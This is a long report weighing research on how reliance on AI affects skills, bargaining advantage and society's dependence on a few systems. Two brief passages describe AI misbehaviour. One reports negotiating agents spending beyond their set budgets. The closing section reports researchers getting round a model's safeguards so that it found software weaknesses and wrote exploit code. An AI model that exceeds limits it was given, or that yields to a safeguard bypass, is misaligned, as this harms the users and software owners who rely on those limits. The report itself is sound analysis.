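The strongest claim that experts have lost a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. An AI system can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

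A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But as the review points out, the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so the season, a longer trend or a change in the kind of patients could explain some of the fall. The study also did not compare these doctors with others whose centres had not introduced AI. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

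A later Norwegian trial tested for the same harm and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

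| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which may mean that they never relied on it and so had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and two years of ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

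Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore be temporary. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it. A doctor who carries that habit into an unaided examination could miss an adenoma that she is still able to recognise. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose that ability. Although a missed growth is just as bad for the patient either way, this would make the Polish result closer to trying less than to deskilling.

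### Judging the news for a month

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, report what looks like a faster decline. In three sessions over four weeks, they asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week one, almost entirely because participants recognised fewer of the fakes.

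The researchers acknowledge that the study had no control group that judged the news without ever using AI. Participants might have become bored after doing the same task three times for a fixed fee, and the later items may have been harder.

The researchers also measured accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared. This is a better test of lasting loss because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy was slightly higher in week two than in week one, then 6.8 points lower than in week one by week four, a drop that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Rani and colleagues conclude that the larger fall came at least partly from short-term dependence or fatigue within each session, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

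The data don't fully support the popular version of the result. The fall of 15 points was measured from the end of the first session, after people had already used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a fall from performance before the study began. Each participant also discussed only about 12 news items with the chatbot during the month. It would be surprising if so little use had damaged a skill that adults exercise every day.

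The more useful finding may be what participants believed about their own progress. Eighteen of the 67 (27%) initially doubted that the chatbot was teaching them anything but came to believe that it was. Average unaided accuracy did not improve on either measure. One of the 18 reported learning to look for a story in several credible sources, which is good advice, but the final test required people to judge the item in front of them. The 27% is a rough figure, because the researchers sorted these accounts by hand and quote the same participant as an example of two opposite types. Still, it suggests that feeling that you are learning from a chatbot is not evidence that you are.

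### Practice that teaches nothing

Experiments on people learning something new are more convincing, because researchers can assign the learners at random and don't have to rely on anyone's memory of the past. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to PsyPost, the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms and covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

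One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped to prepare. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it gave students hints rather than the answer. Everyone then took a test without AI.

KQED reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% lower on the test. These figures are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues found that students used the chatbot as a crutch, and that the safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test.

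Both AI groups seemed far ahead during practice, but even the better tutor, which more than doubled students' success in practice, did not improve their test results. The experiment supports the idea that hints are safer than answers, and its evidence is stronger than that from Liu and colleagues' experiment because the students did not choose which version they used. However, it gives no reason to think that this tutor taught more than a textbook did.

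Adults learning at work had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

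The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, with the largest gap in finding errors, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the control group's score, so it is proportionally larger than the 17% in the Turkish trial. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Developers without AI ran into more errors while they worked, and Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned by fixing those errors.

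The researchers watched recordings of everyone's screens and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking only about concepts or by having the AI explain the code it wrote. These groups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, so they learned about as much as the control group or more. The other three groups averaged between 24% and 39%. People who had the AI do the whole task were the fastest, at under 20 minutes. The lowest-scoring group repeatedly asked the AI to debug their code and took 31 minutes, longer than any other group.

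Only a handful of people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves. The researchers also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which does little to encourage learning, though many workplaces do the same. Both researchers did the study at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, so they had no commercial reason to want this result.

The quiz came straight after the tasks. There is less evidence on whether such gaps last, but Dolan describes a trial by André Barcaui in which university students researched a presentation using either a chatbot or traditional methods. Those who used the chatbot remembered significantly less about the topic 45 days later. In other experiments, with thousands of participants, people who read a chatbot's summary of a subject understood it less deeply than people who searched the Web, even when both groups received identical facts. The chatbot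 readers also put in less effort and then wrote shorter, less original advice.

### When learners do as well with AI

Some experiments have found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with or without Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned written instructions into code. Those who used Codex made more progress and fewer errors during training. On a test without it, they did about as well as the others, and a week later they did slightly but not significantly better.

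The difference from the Trio experiment may be due to how much the learners had to do themselves. The beginners had to modify code by hand after writing code with Codex, so they still got some practice without the AI, while the developers learning Trio could let the assistant do everything.

Results across many studies are mixed, but more negative than positive. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI in programming education, about two thirds of which reported that overreliance led to superficial learning. This count doesn't show how large the harm was or how well the studies measured it.

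AI tools built for teaching may do better than general chatbots. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a structured teaching system gained about 0.56 standard deviations more from a session than those who used a plain assistant. This estimate is imprecise, with a range from 0.10 to 1.05. The system's advantage over a model told to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment compared AI tools only with one another, so it supports designing better tools but doesn't show whether a student should use AI or attend a class.

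These results are evidence against the general claim that AI prevents learning. The harm seems to depend on whether learners still have to do the part of the task that teaches the skill. With an ordinary chatbot, they can choose whether to do that part themselves, and 61% of the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose to get the answer instead.

### Skills and the abilities beneath them

Many people fear that AI will make humans less intelligent in general. Trent Cash, Megan Kelly, Brooke Macnamara and Evan Risko consider this fear in a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which Dolan summarises. They distinguish specific skills, such as solving algebra problems or flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it).

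They mostly agree with the pessimists about skills. They think that handing tasks to AI almost certainly impairs learning, and that existing skills decay without practice. But they expect basic abilities to be much more resilient, because practice at any particular task changes them little. For example, if years of long division do not increase a person's working memory, giving it up should not reduce working memory much.

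This argument is theoretical and draws on older research, because nobody has yet studied people over decades of AI use. Cash and colleagues leave open whether AI poses particular dangers in early childhood, and whether people who use it for years become worse at judging what they know. For example, long-term users might remember an AI system's idea as their own.

A survey that Dolan also describes found that heavy users of AI did worse on tests of critical thinking, especially if they were young. The survey can't show that AI caused the lower scores, because people who find analysis difficult or dull have more reason to give it to a chatbot and would probably have scored lower anyway.

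### Calculators and satellite navigation

People often answer these worries by pointing out that society survived the calculator. MIT News instead uses the calculator as a warning. It says it is well documented that calculators have weakened people's mathematics and that satellite navigation has weakened their sense of direction, but it gives no figures for either.

It is easy to confuse losing a skill with never learning it or choosing not to use it. An adult who learned long division at school and can no longer do it has lost a skill. A driver who has followed spoken directions since moving to a new city may never have learned its streets, though her sense of direction may be as good as ever. Another driver knows the way to work but uses spoken directions anyway. None of them has much of a problem as long as the tool works, and each has gained time for something else.

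AI differs from these tools in two ways that make the comparison less reassuring. A calculator replaces one narrow skill and the person still decides which sum to do, while a chatbot can take over reading the question, choosing a method, doing the work and writing the conclusion. A chatbot's mistakes are also harder to notice. A calculator is almost never wrong unless someone presses the wrong key, and a rough estimate usually reveals that. A driver with out-of-date directions finds out when she reaches the closed road. Someone given a false answer about a tenancy agreement may not find out until they are in court, if at all.

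If the tool will always be available, many skills are probably not worth the effort of keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI improves. The case for keeping a skill is stronger when other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, whatever device she has. Some skills also matter in an emergency, when the tool may be unavailable (see the section on society's dependence). Enjoying a skill or being proud of it is also reason enough to keep it.

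### Keeping the ability to check the tool

People need to be able to check AI's work even if they never lose access to AI. For most other skills, a working tool is a full substitute. A person who can't multiply loses nothing while the calculator is right. But the ability to notice an AI system's errors is useful only when the system is wrong, which is when it can't replace that ability. A second AI system can help, though it will share some of the first one's mistakes.

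A reviewer who loses skill can end up adding more errors than she removes, as the formula for human review in an earlier section shows. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a skilled reviewer corrects 60% of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers. The error rate after her review is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%. Years later, out of practice, she corrects only 30% of the errors and overturns 4% of the right answers. The error rate is now 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 10.6%, so her review, which once cut the system's error rate by almost half, now raises it slightly. Neither change in her reviewing would be obvious to someone watching her work.

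Her employer would not notice a loss of skill from the daily results either, because the team performs well as long as the AI does, whether or not its members could still do the job without it. Similarly, the Turkish students' practice scores hid what they had failed to learn. An organisation would have to test its staff without AI to find out, and few have a reason to do so until something goes wrong.

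In the Trio experiment, Shen and Tamkin tested error-finding, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise AI-written code. Troublingly, the AI group did worst at error-finding. The Decoder also points out that the developers who are supposed to check AI's code may fail to learn how because they use AI.

This argument applies only to checks that require the reviewer to understand the work, such as reading a scan or following a proof. Looking up a cited case or reading the leaflet in a medicine box takes no expertise. The woman with the blood pressure tablets didn't lose a skill by asking a chatbot, because she didn't have one before.

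Some people will need this skill even if AI becomes so accurate that human reviewers mostly introduce mistakes, as the earlier section showed can happen. Somebody has to establish that the system is that accurate and notice if an update makes it worse, which requires being able to recognise a right answer without being told. Preserving the skill for routine review may be a waste of effort in some fields, and a field may need far fewer people with the skill than it has now.

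Most of today's senior doctors and programmers learned their work before chatbots existed, so studies of how well they supervise AI measure skills they built without it. If AI keeps beginners from learning to find errors, the damage will become visible only when those beginners are in charge of checking its work.

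## Who gains an advantage from using AI better?

People who keep their own skills can still lose out to someone who has a better AI system or uses the same one better. How much this matters depends on whether they are competing. The woman with the blood pressure tablets doesn't get a worse answer about ibuprofen because her neighbour has a more accurate chatbot. But if the two of them are haggling over a used car through AI agents, every pound the neighbour's agent wins comes from her.

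A person can gain from AI and still fall behind. When only one person can win a job or a contract, an applicant's ranking matters more than the quality of her application. Suppose AI improves one applicant's covering letter from 60 marks to 70, and her rivals' letters from 60 to 85. Her letter is better than it was, but she is less likely to get the job.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a better system helps its user at someone else's expense. In the experiment, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The researchers turned each person's answers into a system prompt for their agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then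 listed items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without asking the employees for approval.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Without random assignment, keen traders might have picked the better model and done well because they were keen. The repeated runs also let the researchers compare results for the same person or object across models. Only one run counted, and employees did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In that run, which was all Opus, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

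In the mixed runs, people completed about two more deals with an Opus agent than with a Haiku agent. Across all the runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates the cost of a weak buying agent, since the two groups of deals may not have involved the same goods. The $2.45 estimate comes from comparing prices for the same item.

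People who lose a few dollars because their AI agent is weaker usually still gain from the deal, but less than they could have. Suppose a seller would accept $6 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $18. Two evenly matched agents might settle on $12, which leaves each person $6 better off. If the buyer's agent is weaker and the price rises by $2.45, she still gains $3.55, about 40% less than she would have with evenly matched agents.

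Employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair to both, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average can hide unfairness in both directions, because a 1 and a 7 also average 4, but Anthropic also showed people their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345), although with so few people it doesn't rule out a real preference. Noticing would be even harder outside an experiment, because someone who sells a bike for $38 never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

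The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and nobody was trying to trick their agents. Anthropic makes both models and charges more for Opus, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger model is worth having. It is also unclear whether better agents made the whole market work better. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The all-Opus run that counted produced 186 of them, so the other three averaged about 199. The extra deals Opus users made may just have been deals that Haiku users missed.

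### Weaker agents in other negotiations

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern with older models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargain against itself, and then replaced one side with a weaker model. Sellers with a weaker agent earned 9.5% less on average, and buyers with one paid about 2% more, or $400 on a $20,000 car. In Anthropic's market, buyers and sellers lost about equally from having the weaker model, so which side loses more seems to depend on the setting.

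Some of the losses in these simulations were absolute, because buying agents went over budget. The researchers gave each agent a budget and told it to reject any higher price, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, overspent in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%. The stronger models mostly stayed below 3%, which is still a high rate for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give a reason to doubt that the stronger model always wins. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much of the product customers were likely to want. Because the researchers set the costs and probabilities, they could calculate the largest total profit the agents could have made and how the agents divided the profit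 they did make.

Stronger models increased the total profit. The strongest tier achieved 98.9% of the possible profit before counting the cost of delay, and the weakest achieved 91.0%. The weakest tier also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did.

But the company that made a model predicted who got the larger share better than the model's strength did. When both sides used the same model, buyers took on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. As a seller, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the profit against the other companies' best models. Within one company's range, however, the stronger model did tend to get the larger share, as Project Deal also found. A firm choosing between providers would therefore learn more from testing each model as a buyer or a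 seller than from a general leaderboard.

People may not need an agent to bargain well. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in trading games, and found that people playing each other earned about as much in total as models playing each other. The models made more cautious offers that conceded more, and other models usually accepted them. These results don't show how a model would do against a person, but conceding more could leave it worse off against a tough bargainer.

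### The same agent with different instructions

Two people with the same system can also get different results because they tell it different things. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could sell it elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents were in effect dividing $4,000. Each person wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in as many simulations as they liked, and earned a bigger bonus if their agents got more of the money. Other people negotiated over the car themselves.

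Imas and colleagues found that when AI agents bargained on people's behalf, the results depended heavily on who had written the agents' instructions. People's characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17% of the variation in results, although the agents knew nothing about their owners. Embeddings of the instructions, which are numerical summaries of the text, accounted for 63%. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, even though the agents were identical. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. They also found that better models made little difference.

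In Project Deal, by contrast, the model made a clear difference but the style of instruction did not. Some employees had told Claude to bargain hard, and others had told it to be nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with, and the difference was not significant after accounting for that. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more.

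Differences between the two experiments may explain these results. In the car experiment, people wrote a whole strategy themselves. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone about items and prices, so even someone who would never have thought to set a minimum price was likely to give one. An interview like this probably reduces differences in how well people instruct an agent. The employees' instructions also concerned the agent's manner, which may matter less than the terms it holds out for.

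Liang and Xu's results support this. The most influential setting in their experiment was patience, meaning how much the agent was told it would lose by continuing to bargain. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. A firm can choose this setting regardless of how much it would actually lose from delay. The best choice varied with the role and the model, so a rule such as "always tell the agent to be patient" would sometimes backfire. They also describe a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations, and strategy in the instructions again appeared to be central.

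A user can also get a worse price by telling an agent their full budget. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Giving the agent a limit below the most one would pay should help, but it risks losing the deal.

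An agent with too little information about its owner may negotiate well for the wrong thing. In Project Deal, Claude bought one man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In Project Swap, Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but few people would let someone choose their holiday with so limited a grasp of their preferences.

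### When AI helps the weakest most, and when it harms them

Ordinary work, unlike negotiation, is not designed as a contest. Two well-known field studies give conflicting evidence on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between weaker and stronger performers in such work.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour with it on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained the most, in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant was trained on earlier conversations, including those of the best workers, so its suggestions could pass some of their habits on to beginners.

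The Norwegian colonoscopy trial in the previous section looks similar, since AI helped the inexperienced doctors find more polyps but did not help the experienced ones.

In a five-month experiment in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners access to a business assistant that ran on GPT-4. The published version of the paper reports no detectable effect on revenues and profits overall. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

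That difference may explain why the two studies disagree. A support worker receives a suggested reply to one customer's problem. A good reply is much the same whoever sends it, and the customer's reaction shows within minutes whether it worked. An owner who asks how to increase profits might be told to cut prices, advertise, or stock something new. She has to choose between them and may not know for months whether she chose well. Novices in the call centre got the judgement they lacked from the assistant, whereas the business owners had to rely on their own.

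Suppose an AI assistant makes five suggestions, of which two would raise a business owner's profits by 15% and three would lower them by 15%. An owner who picks one at random can expect a change of 0.4 × 15% − 0.6 × 15% = −3%. One who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time can expect 0.8 × 15% − 0.2 × 15% = +9%. Both owners received the same advice, but the first would do better on average without it. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School raises the same issue about people who receive five ideas from AI and pick the wrong one.

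This explanation is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant but not owners' ability to choose among its suggestions. Struggling owners may have had less money to carry out good advice, for instance, or the same advice may have suited healthy businesses better. GPT-4 is also an old model. One that gathered more information about each business might make fewer harmful suggestions, so owners would need to rely less on their own judgement.

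Still, the explanation fits other evidence. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment all had the same assistant, but how much they learned varied widely with how they used it. Anthropic estimates that in sessions with its coding agent, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to write the code. If that is typical, AI should narrow the gap between good and bad coders but leave much of the gap between people who know what to ask for and people who don't.

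The gap also depends on how an organisation arranges the work. In Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, people judge a case without seeing the AI's answer, and the procedure determines when that answer is accepted. People who are bad at judging advice therefore do not have to judge it. The method helped the least accurate people most.

Some workers also lose when AI narrows the skill gap between them and others. If a novice with an AI assistant can do most of what a veteran does, the veteran has less reason to expect higher pay than the novice, even though the veteran is no worse at the job than before.

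### Access to the strongest systems

Most people do not pay for the AI they use. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users has a paid plan. The others have a limited number of messages, may see advertising, and may get a different model. This probably matters little for the woman's question about ibuprofen, but it matters more if she has to negotiate with a company that pays for the best model available.

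Some AI systems are not for sale. OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote most of them, so a mathematician who had spent years on one of those problems could not have bought the tool used to solve it first.

Gaps in basic use have narrowed in some respects. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on ChatGPT conversations found that the share of users with typically female names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. It also found that by May 2025 the number of users was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But faster growth from a low base doesn't necessarily close a gap. If use triples from 2% to 6% of people in one country while it rises from 40% to 50% in another, the gap grows from 38 percentage points to 44. These figures also count users rather than measure benefits,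 and the Kenyan experiment suggests that not everyone who gets access will benefit.

AI agents could still help the people who have the least help now. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants mostly serve the wealthy, and that an agent could do some of the same work for anyone, such as challenging an unfair charge or comparing the small print of two contracts. At present, people often put up with a bad deal because fighting it would take more time than it is worth.

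Whether an agent can do this also depends on the companies it deals with. Many online platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service, or block it. Pattison and colleagues see Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity as a sign that American courts are moving towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Platforms have reason to be cautious, since automated traffic can overload a website and criminals also use bots. But a shop that is allowed to refuse customers' agents while running its own has an advantage that customers can't overcome by using a better model.

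### Does competition force people to rely on AI?

Some people who use AI would prefer that neither they nor their rivals did. The estimates from Project Deal show how this can happen. Suppose a buyer and a seller both have the weaker agent, and either can switch to the stronger one for an extra $1 per deal, a price invented for this example. The table shows how much each would gain or lose compared with both having the weaker agent.

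| | Seller keeps weaker agent | Seller switches |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps weaker agent | Buyer $0, seller $0 | Buyer −$2.68, seller +$1.68 |
| Buyer switches | Buyer +$1.45, seller −$2.45 | Buyer −$1.23, seller −$0.77 |

The buyer and seller are each better off switching to a stronger agent, whatever the other does. But if both switch, their advantages almost cancel out. The price rises by only 23 cents, each has paid a dollar, and both are worse off than if neither had switched. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any other benefits of a stronger agent, such as finding goods its owner likes better, which could make switching worthwhile for everyone.

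A firm that relies on AI may give up things other than money, such as time spent checking or practice for its staff. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes after an executive told developers to double their output. A developer who insisted on reading every line would have missed the target. Similarly, a firm that checks everything can look slow and expensive beside one that doesn't, at least until the second firm's mistakes are discovered.

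Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that where agents outcompete people on speed or cost, some institutions will come to consist only of agents, and that this change will be hard to slow. Anthropic sells agents, and the paper gives no date for its prediction.

There is some experimental evidence, though not from a contest, that delegating to AI can suit each person and still be bad for the group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people who had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents that shared a budget. The researchers did not compare the agents with people doing the task themselves,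 so the groups might have done no better without AI.

The usual reply is that falling prices and open models will narrow the gap. If almost everyone can soon afford an agent nearly as good as the best, nobody gains much from having a slightly better one, and keeping up costs little. There are signs of this in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, where DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, earned the second-highest total profit of nine models as a seller. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also made a small open model as persuasive as a leading one.

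Falling prices are a good answer to the worry about better systems, as long as the best systems do not improve just as fast. In a contest, someone using last year's best model at a tenth of the price is still at a disadvantage against someone using this year's. Zhu and colleagues worry in particular about shoppers who bargain using a small model on their phone against merchants who run a large one in a data centre.

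Giving everyone the same model is a weaker answer to the worry that some people will use AI better than others. The Kenyan business owners all had the same assistant, and the people in the car experiment wrote their instructions on equal terms, but their results still differed widely. If everyone had the same model, differences in how well people use it would account for more of who gains an advantage.

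Cheaper models also don't reduce the pressure to use one. In the table, a buyer who keeps the weaker agent loses nothing until the seller switches, and then loses $2.68. Going without a good agent costs more as more people have one. If switching were free instead of costing a dollar, both sides would switch sooner, and they would still lose practice and skip checks.

However, this pressure exists only where people compete, and much of what they ask AI for involves no competition. The woman with the tablets can read the leaflet instead of asking the chatbot, and she loses nothing even if her neighbours use AI.

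## What happens when a whole society relies on a few systems?

Some risks of relying on AI depend on how many people use the same few systems, and no single user can see or remove these risks. One model's mistake can mislead millions of people at once, and all its users can lose access on the same day. The public knowledge that people and models draw on may also shrink if fewer people add to it.

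### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an adviser the same question, and every adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong. If each person has a separate adviser and the errors are independent, the number of people who get a wrong answer averages 50 and is almost always between 30 and 70. If all 1,000 ask one AI system and get the same answer, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that everybody is.

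| Who people ask | Average number misled | Chance that at least half are misled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate advisers | 50 | Practically zero |
| Five independent systems, 200 people each | 50 | About 1 in 860 |
| One system | 50 | 1 in 20 |

If a wrong answer costs each person £10 whatever happens to the others, the expected loss is £500 in every row. The difference between the rows matters when the harm grows faster than the number of people misled. For example, if 50 of a sound bank's 1,000 customers wrongly hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their savings, the bank can pay them, but it may fail if all 1,000 do the same.

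Scattered errors are also easier to notice. Someone whose adviser was wrong has a 95% chance of finding that her neighbour heard something different. If they both asked the same system, their answers match and seem to confirm each other. One advantage of a shared mistake is that, once somebody notices it, the provider can correct it for everyone with a single update.

Shared errors can also hit the same people repeatedly. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about one suitable applicant in ten million is rejected by all ten. If all ten use one screening system with the same error rate, and it judges an application the same way each time, one suitable applicant in five is rejected by all ten.

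Real life falls between these extremes. There are several large providers, but their models often make the same mistakes, as an earlier section showed. Five providers are therefore safer than one, but less safe than the table suggests.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, gives another reason to want more than one system. In its model, an AI system learns from what people believe and passes a summary back to them. Replacing several specialised local systems with one global system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. This is a mathematical result, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be with real chatbots.

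### When a system stops working

On 18 November 2025, many users lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many of the world's websites. Cloudflare said a database change had doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection software, causing the software to crash. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Someone who planned to use Claude whenever ChatGPT failed could have lost access to both, because both depended on Cloudflare.

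A backup can also fail because too many people need it at once. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024, and TechCrunch suggested at the time that people switching from ChatGPT may have overloaded the other two.

Some of the best evidence on what people do without a chatbot comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian software developers with developers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so some developers may have recovered by regaining access rather than by learning to work without ChatGPT.

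### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

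The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models already on sale could do the same. This is one side's account, though the government did lift the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a filter against the technique. Users regained access the next day.

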